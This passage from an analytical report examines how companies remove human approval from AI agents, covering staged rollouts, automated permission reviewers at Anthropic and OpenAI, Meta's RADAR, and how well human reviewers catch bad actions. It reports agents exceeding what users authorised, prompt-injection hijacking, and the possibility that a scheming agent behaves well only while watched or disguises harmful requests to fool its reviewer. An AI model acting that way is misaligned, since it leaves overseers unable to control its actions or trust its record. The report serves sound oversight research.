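Weber and Taneja present their pilot as an illustration of the mechanism, and it doesn't test whether the rule works. They reported no promotions or demotions, and no check of whether promoted agents went on to perform well. Each part of the pilot used 40 to 60 prompts, with one model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. Turning a professional's materials into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The average fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and returned to 0.957 with a different way of generating answers. These scores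 came before any human review.

### A promotion decision

Suppose a shop's refund agent proposes refunds and a reviewer approves or corrects each one. The shop uses windows of 200 refunds, sets the limit for ρ at 3%, and has no automatic scorer. The reviewer corrects 16 refunds in the first window (8%) and five in the fourth (2.5%). The rate has fallen and is below the limit, so the only remaining requirement is the manager's authorisation.

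Before signing, the manager also checks how many planted errors the reviewer caught. The shop had planted 20 wrong refunds in each of the first and fourth windows, separate from the 200. The reviewer caught 16 in the first window and five in the fourth.

| | First window | Fourth window |
|---|---|---|
| Real refunds corrected | 16 of 200 | 5 of 200 |
| Planted mistakes caught | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
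| Estimated real mistakes | 16 ÷ 0.80 = 20 | 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 |
| Estimated error rate | 10% | 10% |

The agent hasn't improved, and ρ fell only because the reviewer caught fewer mistakes. Twenty planted mistakes give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, and they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. But even if the reviewer caught half of the real mistakes, the agent would be making about ten per window, a 5% error rate, which is over the limit.

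The manager should refuse the promotion and also fix the review, which already lets through about 15 wrong refunds in each window. If the shop required 95% of refunds to pass, an automatic scorer that recognised all 20 mistakes would have blocked the promotion, because only 90% would have passed. Human authorisation would have added little if the manager had seen only the 2.5% figure.

Demotion has a similar weakness. Once the agent works alone, a person corrects it only when an exception comes up, so ρ may stay low because people review so little of its work. The demotion rule works only if someone keeps checking a share of ordinary refunds.

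### A staged rollout

Weber and Taneja's agent goes from having every output approved to working alone in a single step. A company can add smaller steps and limit what the agent could damage at each one. For a shop that handles 400 refunds a day, the stages might look like this, with invented limits:

| Stage | Human check | Customers | Value | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running without effect | Staff decide every refund themselves | All | None | Read orders only |
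| Approval of every action | Before each refund | 10% | Up to $50 each | Refund the original card after approval |
| Retrospective review | Every refund, the next morning | 10% | Up to $50 each, $1,000 a day | Refund the original card |
| Sampled audit | A random 5% of refunds | All | Up to $50 each, $10,000 a day | Refund the original card |

**Running without effect.** In what engineers usually call shadow mode, the new system logs what it would have done while the existing one keeps acting (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The shop's staff should decide each refund before they see the agent's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. When the two disagree, somebody has to work out who was right, because the staff make mistakes too. The shop can start earlier by running the agent on last year's requests. Angelidis and colleagues recommend this for disaster mapping, where public archives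 hold old requests, the images available at the time and the maps analysts delivered.

Shadow mode takes few resources to run and is nearly harmless, but it can't show how the agent responds to the results of its own actions. If the agent would have started by asking the customer for a photo, nobody learns what it would have done with the photo.

**Approval of every action.** The agent now uses the real payment system, and a person allows or refuses each refund. This is the stage at which to measure the correction rate and plant mistakes. Limiting the agent to 10% of customers reduces the possible harm and cuts the reviewer's load from 400 requests a day to about 40, which lowers the risk of the mechanical approval that *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) warns about.

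**Retrospective review.** At this stage the shop removes the checkpoint. The agent pays refunds immediately, and a person checks all of them the next morning. The daily cap stops the agent from paying out more than $1,000 before someone looks. The payment system, rather than the agent, should enforce the cap.

Next-morning review suits refunds because a wrong one costs at most $50, but it is much less suitable for actions that can't be undone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring an earlier version of an agent doesn't reverse what the agent has already done to the outside world. For agents that modify records or trigger outside processes, it suggests shadow mode or approval may be more appropriate than a limited live trial.

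**Sampled audit.** The agent now serves every customer, and an auditor checks about 20 of its 400 daily refunds. If 1% of refunds are wrong, the agent makes about four mistakes a day and the auditor finds one roughly every five days. The auditor can notice if the error rate climbs to 10%, but most individual mistakes will go uncorrected, so a company should move to this stage only if it can tolerate them.

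Raising the limit on refunds an agent can issue without approval also gives it more autonomy. Two hundred good refunds under $50 are poor evidence about refunds of $500, partly because customers who wouldn't bother to cheat for $50 may try it for $500. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires fresh evidence for any change that allows a new kind of consequential request. It also distinguishes evidence that an agent can analyse a problem from evidence that it can act on its analysis without approval. A good record in shadow mode is mostly evidence that the agent can analyse problems.

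Before each stage, the company should know what it would do if things went wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer systems, lists questions to answer before giving an agent more authority. They include which tools the agent can call, which of those tools can make changes, how the agent expresses uncertainty, and what would trigger a reversal.

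### Changing the agent along the way

The agent may change before a staged rollout is finished. Suppose each stage takes three months and the company switches to a new model every six. If every new model has to start again in shadow mode, the company will replace each one just as it finishes the approval stage, and will never remove the checkpoint.

Keeping the old model until the rollout is finished preserves the evidence, but the company may miss out on a better agent in the meantime. Carrying the old record over to the new model is quicker but riskier, because the new model may make different mistakes. *Soei* (2026) proposes a compromise for coding agents. It grants autonomy for each class of task when the agent passes a fixed set of tests, and automatically demotes the agent if a model upgrade makes the results worse. These tests take far less time than a new rollout but cover only the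 situations somebody thought to save.

Removing checkpoints in stages also assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, could take advantage of an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. An agent that behaved well only under supervision would have a spotless record until the sampled-audit stage, when most of its actions would go unchecked for the first time. Random audits the agent can't predict and permanent limits on what it can access would help.

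### Evidence from two deployments

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), by an author at Microsoft Azure Networking, describes deployed agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large cloud network. For each category of fault, the agents first suggest repairs, then make them with approval, then make them with human review afterwards, and finally work without human involvement. They advance only when their success rate, repair time, unnecessary or incorrect actions, reversals and human overrides have all stayed within set limits for a minimum period.

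For well-understood faults, the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents without a person, in minutes rather than the hours people took. They make unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs visibly affected customers. This is good evidence that staged removal can work under favourable conditions. Network faults recur often, a health check shows quickly whether a repair worked, and the system requires every action to be reversible. A company that screens job applicants has none of these advantages. Malik doesn't give the promotion limits or the number of incidents, so other companies can't copy the rule or judge how demanding it was. Without a comparison, it is also hard to tell how much of this success came from the stages and how much from automatic reversal.

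In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) take the more cautious course of keeping approval until they have evidence for removing it. PegasusAI Studio is a web platform where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. It has three levels of autonomy: at "assist" the agent only answers and proposes, at "approve" it acts but needs confirmation for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and the developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

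Under that default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's own project and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change the settings that control its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting computation to the shared machines, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The agent's freedom inside the project folders is therefore justified by the limited harm it can do there, since Thareja and colleagues don't present a track record to support it.

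Thareja and colleagues might later let agents resubmit a computation after a repair without human approval. In one case, an agent was helping to reconstruct the first images of a black hole, and two runs failed because some required software packages were missing. With the user's approval, the agent rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts of the next run succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure. Thareja and colleagues don't treat a few such successes as enough to remove the checkpoint, which is reasonable because they chose the cases themselves.

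Studio can now collect better evidence. After a failed run, it records whether the user asked the assistant for help, whether the user ran the job again and how that run ended. It then asks whether the assistant's suggestion fixed the problem. At the time of writing, there was no feedback data to evaluate.

Even when the answers arrive, they may not settle whether approval can be removed. A user can refuse two suggestions, then report that a better third one worked. Approvals and refusals would show much more directly what the agent would have done without a checkpoint, but they aren't on the published list of what Studio always records. The users so far have mainly been the developers and collaborators who know the underlying software well. They are more likely than newcomers to spot a bad repair before approving it, so a good record with them would be weak evidence for removing approval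 for everyone else.

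## The case for replacing human approval with automated review

Removing approval in stages only works if people review the agent's work closely before each stage gives it more autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, doubt that people will. Both companies now offer a mode in which an automated reviewer allows or refuses the agent's riskier actions, and few of those actions reach the user.

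### How prompts push users to switch protection off

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. Users who got tired of the requests could run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure and interferes with tasks that need the network. They could also use a setting that skips every prompt, which takes no work but offers no protection. A strict checkpoint can therefore leave people less safe than a looser one that they would keep on.

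*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about OpenAI's Codex. Frustrated users give the agent full access, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand.

Both companies divide the work in roughly the same way: fixed rules or a sandbox handle most actions, a model reviews the ones that could do damage, and a person reviews the few cases where the model keeps refusing. In the net-value formula, this reduces c, the cost of reviewing an action, to the price of a model call. It should also keep the catch rate from falling as requests pile up. The automated reviewer only has to do better than the person who would actually be approving requests, not better than a careful reviewer, so the argument depends heavily on whom the companies compare it with.

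Automated review is also attractive for its speed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The keenest users may have adopted it first, so the effect of the mode itself is probably smaller than 25%.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic built auto mode to stop dangerous actions with four causes. The agent may be overeager and do more than the user authorised. It may make an honest mistake about how much an action will affect. An outsider may hijack it through a file or web page (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned. Anthropic tuned the reviewer for the first two because it had real examples of them, including an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository.

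Each proposed action goes through these steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately. So do commands that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without review, since version control lets the user inspect and undo the changes.
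3. **A quick check.** Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a separate model that answers only "block" or "allow". Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **A slower check.** If the quick check blocks the action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons before answering. This second answer decides.
5. **Refusal.** The agent learns that the classifier refused and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

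The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Users can also set limits during a conversation, such as by telling the agent not to publish anything yet. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that such a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a user who needs a guarantee should write a fixed rule.

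The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This stops the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier's decision and keeps out text that outsiders have planted in tool output. But the classifier also misses useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 4127 from a list, the classifier can't check the list to see whose job that is. Anthropic accepted this limitation in exchange for better protection against hijacking.

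The last step works differently when nobody is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the refusal limit. By September, according to Anthropic's documentation, it instead blocked the action and let the agent keep working. An unattended agent can therefore reach the limit without anyone finding out until later.

### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit an approved folder and run local commands without review. When an action would go beyond the sandbox's limits, such as accessing a blocked website, a second Codex agent decides in place of the user whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays as strict as before.

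Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the task and on how a company sets up its sandbox. In this example, 93% of the actions run inside the sandbox without review by a human or by Auto-review. So if a company keeps its only copy of a customer file in a folder that the agent can edit, Auto-review won't protect it.

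OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It reads tool output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. The reviewer could find out who owns job 4127, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer examines the retry and may still refuse it if company policy forbids the action.

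OpenAI uses the reviewer alongside other controls. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company forces Codex to stay in the sandbox, blocks some websites outright and writes fixed rules for particular commands. OpenAI also logs prompts, approvals and results. A company that copies only the reviewer would have much weaker protection than OpenAI.

### Error rates the companies measured

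Both companies tested their reviewers before recommending them.

| Developer | Test cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees' real actions | 10,000 | 0.4% falsely blocked |
| Anthropic | Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic | Synthetic attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| OpenAI | Real requests that users had approved | Not published | 99.1% approved |
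| OpenAI | Synthetic overeager actions | Not published | 90.3% caught |
| OpenAI | Synthetic hijacking attempts | Not published | 99.3% caught |

The 52 overeager actions are the most informative cases because an agent attempted them during real work. But the 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

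In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

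Anthropic also chose to miss more dangerous actions in return for fewer interruptions by adding a slower check to the quick one. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check reduced false blocks to about 0.4%. This is sensible for coding, where the agent can usually find another way. A company whose agent pays suppliers might prefer the quick check alone.

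OpenAI's 99.1% figure measures convenience, because it is the share of user-approved actions that the reviewer also approved. Some of those users may not have read the request, and a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The 90.3% catch rate is better evidence of safety, but it comes from synthetic cases, which OpenAI used because dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's classifier did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the two sets also involved different kinds of harm.

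### Harm in flagged sessions

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, it published a comparison based on real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and how clearly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

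Anthropic found unrequested harm with a severity score of 7 or more in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. These figures cover harm that actually happened, which a set of test cases can't measure.

But auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the users who switched it on may have been doing safer work or had more experience with agents.

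The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so comparing them can mislead if the safety systems flagged the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be 72, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If the systems instead flagged fewer auto-mode sessions than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

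Harm per 1,000 sessions would be a much more useful measure. Better still, Anthropic could have randomly assigned new users to one mode or the other before changing the default. Anthropic's other main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

Anthropic also brought in outside firms to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret until the second test, so the gains weren't limited to attacks Anthropic had already seen.

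Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks switched off. Almost all of the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a serious security disaster involving coding agents that year, responded on a personal blog by asking for "more independent confirmation".

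### Tests with ambiguous instructions

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates when the user's request is vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cleaning up old files or restarting services. Each request stated a clear goal but left out details such as which files or services the agent could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

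Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Auto mode is designed on the assumption that dangerous actions involve running commands, but an agent can sometimes get the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose.

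For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then added a sentence to each request to specify what the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved with the added sentence |
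|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

On the original requests, none of the three reviewers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones.

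This is because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the benchmark's answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. No reviewer could reliably make the right decision without knowing the rule.

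Using a stronger model as the reviewer doesn't supply the missing rule either. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from ten to one of 24 for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the second check and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a refusal to approve the action. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, switching to the stronger model increased false blocks from 23 to 134.

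The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the sentence included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. In the original runs, 91 of 384 had ended with changes that the user hadn't authorised. However, the researchers wrote their sentences from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct, while real users will forget things.

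A human reviewer may know something the agent doesn't, as the user in the example knows whose files are whose. But the user can explain that in one sentence at the start, while catching the mistake later means reading every deletion request. When a user can state limits in advance, asking for them at the start is probably a better use of that person's time than asking them to approve each action.

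Yang and colleagues also tested reviewers with and without access to tool output. Across nine models, reviewers given the rules but not the output missed 60% of the attempts to cancel the wrong job, compared with 4% when they could see the output. Anthropic may still be right to hide it, since these tests didn't include attackers who target the reviewer, but hiding it weakens review more than Anthropic's description suggests.

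We can apply the error rates to the earlier deletion example, where one proposed deletion in 200 is harmful and catching it saves $5,000. Suppose an automated review costs five cents, and a false block costs only $2 because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Net value per action | Damage still done per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 80% | $15.00 | $5.00 |
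| Tired person | 8% | −$3.00 | $23.00 |
| Automated, with Anthropic's March error rates | 83% | $20.70 | $4.25 |
| Automated, missing 80% and falsely blocking 30% | 20% | $4.35 | $20.00 |

Automated review is so cheap that even the weak version is worth using when there would otherwise be no review. But a company that replaced a careful person with it on ambiguous work would suffer four times as much damage.

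### Mistakes the agent and reviewer share

A second reviewer adds the most protection when it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose one in 200 of the actions an agent proposes is harmful, and the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones at random. Then one action in 2,000 does harm. If half of the harmful actions come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and still misses 10% of the rest, its miss rate rises to 55% and about one action in 360 does harm.

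Claude Code and Codex both use a reviewer from the same company as the agent, and in Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code, the same model acted as both agent and reviewer. Models with similar training may well misread a request in the same way, but this test can't show how often, because any reviewer would have failed without the missing rules. A company can find out by testing its reviewer on mistakes its own agent has made. Synthetic cases are less useful, since whoever invents them may not think of the mistakes that both models tend to make.

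The company also needs to audit a sample of the actions that the reviewer approved, because users will report false blocks, but a wrongly approved action may go unnoticed for months.

Deliberate deception by the agent is harder still to guard against. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving actions it should have refused. The company was working on fixes but didn't expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide guarantees.

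### Meta's RADAR

Meta has gone further with finished code than either company has with individual actions. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without any human review. Meta built it because its developers were producing 51% more changes per month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI, and reviewers couldn't keep up.

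A change written by an AI agent has to pass several tests. Fixed rules first exclude changes to sensitive areas, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, and only lower-risk changes continue. Next, a language model reads the code and must classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. Approved changes wait for a set period before they take effect, so that a person can still reject them.

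RADAR also uses track records, much as supporters of staged removal recommend. Meta's coding agent works from "runbooks", saved instructions for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if it has completed a minimum number of changes, its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, and people rarely rejected or reversed them. A daily limit applies even after it qualifies. Runbooks with strong records can use a looser risk threshold, which lets through the safest 50% of changes instead of the safest 20%.

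By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 into use. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. These results come from live systems, on a far larger scale than Anthropic's or OpenAI's tests.

These rates don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR gets the easy changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then include the remaining 40%, so even before review, an unflagged change would be about 13 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one. Sorting changes by risk could therefore explain much of the fiftyfold difference. The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that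 it didn't put into use itself.

According to a footnote in the paper, Meta's experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If they were right, human review would have delayed those changes without preventing the incidents. However, the experts knew about the automated approval when they made that judgement. A fairer test would send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random.

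RADAR's conditions are also unusually favourable. Meta tests code before release, introduces changes gradually and can reverse most of them quickly. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a similar goal at Anthropic, which is to use the least human review time that doesn't increase reversals or incidents. That goal would be much less suitable for an agent that sends money, because its payments may be impossible to reverse.

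### From option to default

Auto mode went from an experiment to the normal way of using Claude Code in about eight months. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as an optional preview for Team plan customers, and recommended running it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some got a message asking whether they wanted to switch. In late October, Anthropic began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same plans.

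The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Unattended runs, agents built with Anthropic's toolkit, and a configuration for American health data still started with manual approval. OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers. In May, it described Auto-review as a feature that users turn on, although Auto-review already accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside the company.

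Anthropic changed the comparison behind its argument. In March, it said that auto mode was a big improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who read every request carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". By August, it was comparing auto mode with the average user instead. Auto mode may well be safer for that user, and a default has to suit the majority. But careful users who had never changed the setting also got auto mode, and none of the August evidence shows that they are now safer.

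Outsiders can only partly check Anthropic's claims. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, notes that the source code of auto mode isn't public, so researchers have to test it inside Claude Code. OpenAI publishes the code and default policy for Auto-review. Codex still had the highest miss rate in Yang and colleagues' test, but the published material let them trace some of the errors. Even with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it assessed the damage as limited or reversible.

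Both companies still want people involved where mistakes could do serious harm. OpenAI says Auto-review should complement a good sandbox and monitoring, not replace them. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In December, its *Choose a permission mode* still recommended manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

Users can follow this advice and still use auto mode. They can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running certain commands, such as those that publish code to a shared repository, and leave the remaining decisions to the classifier.

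## How often human reviewers catch a bad action

Human reviewers' measured catch rates range from about 5% to about 60%, depending on who is reviewing, what the request shows and how common bad actions are. A company needs to know its own reviewers' catch rate to decide whether a checkpoint is worth having.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The lowest catch rates come from the largest test, which Anthropic ran before making auto mode the default. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous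 command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would also have added very little as a second check. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they refused six, or about 5%. A company that used both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, instead of 89% with auto mode alone.

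Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The 17% is arguably more worrying than the decline, because it means testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even before they had time to tire.

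The testers were not working on their own systems and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, so the experiment could understate how often real users catch bad actions. It could also overstate this, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the work should be easier to spot than a plausible mistake.

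Planting one command per person gives a good estimate of the group's catch rate, with a plausible range of about 12% to 16%, but it can't show how individuals differ. The result would be the same if one tester in seven read every prompt or if every tester read one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could solve much of its problem by finding the careful people. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused in this experiment, or how many auto mode would have blocked, so the comparison only measures how well each catches harmful commands.

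### Higher catch rates in smaller studies

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a much better result for people with no software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven overreached, such as reading their bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

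Three differences from Anthropic's experiment probably explain much of the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants spent a little over two minutes in total on their decisions, too little time to get tired. Seven in 18 actions were overreaching, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session.

The two studies also measured different things. In Yan's study, 79% of these participants blocked a public post saying that the user was travelling, but only 12% blocked a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them presumably thought the call was a good idea, even though it exceeded the instructions.

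Programmers reviewing finished code did somewhat worse than Yan's participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

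A reviewer who reads a request attentively can still miss the problem by checking the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 cases, reviewers did some checking beyond the supplied tests, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could have exposed the mistake in only 35. In five of those, they didn't notice what the evidence meant. In one task, the agent was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example in the instructions could never reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

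Reviewers can also catch more bad actions by refusing more actions overall. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web designs that manipulate users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants supervising a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. If the agent was right, a business would count that as a false block. Participants also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

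These differences affect whether the checkpoint in the earlier deletion example is worth keeping. It costs $5 per action and could prevent up to $25 of damage, so it breaks even at a catch rate of 20%. Keeping it would lose the company $1.60 per action if its reviewers caught bad actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, but would gain it $9.90 at the rate of Yan's participants.

### What users do with approval requests

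According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% it had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

People seem to read a request more closely when they regard the decision as theirs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. Approving a plan is mostly a decision about what to do, whereas approving a shell command is about how to do it. However, the 39% isn't a catch rate, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer another approach.

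Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any Python program run. If dangerous commands were equally common in sessions with and without prompts, and users caught 13.6% of them in sessions with prompts and none in the quarter without, they would catch about 10% overall.

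Skipped prompts also appear in reports of agent failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt had appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

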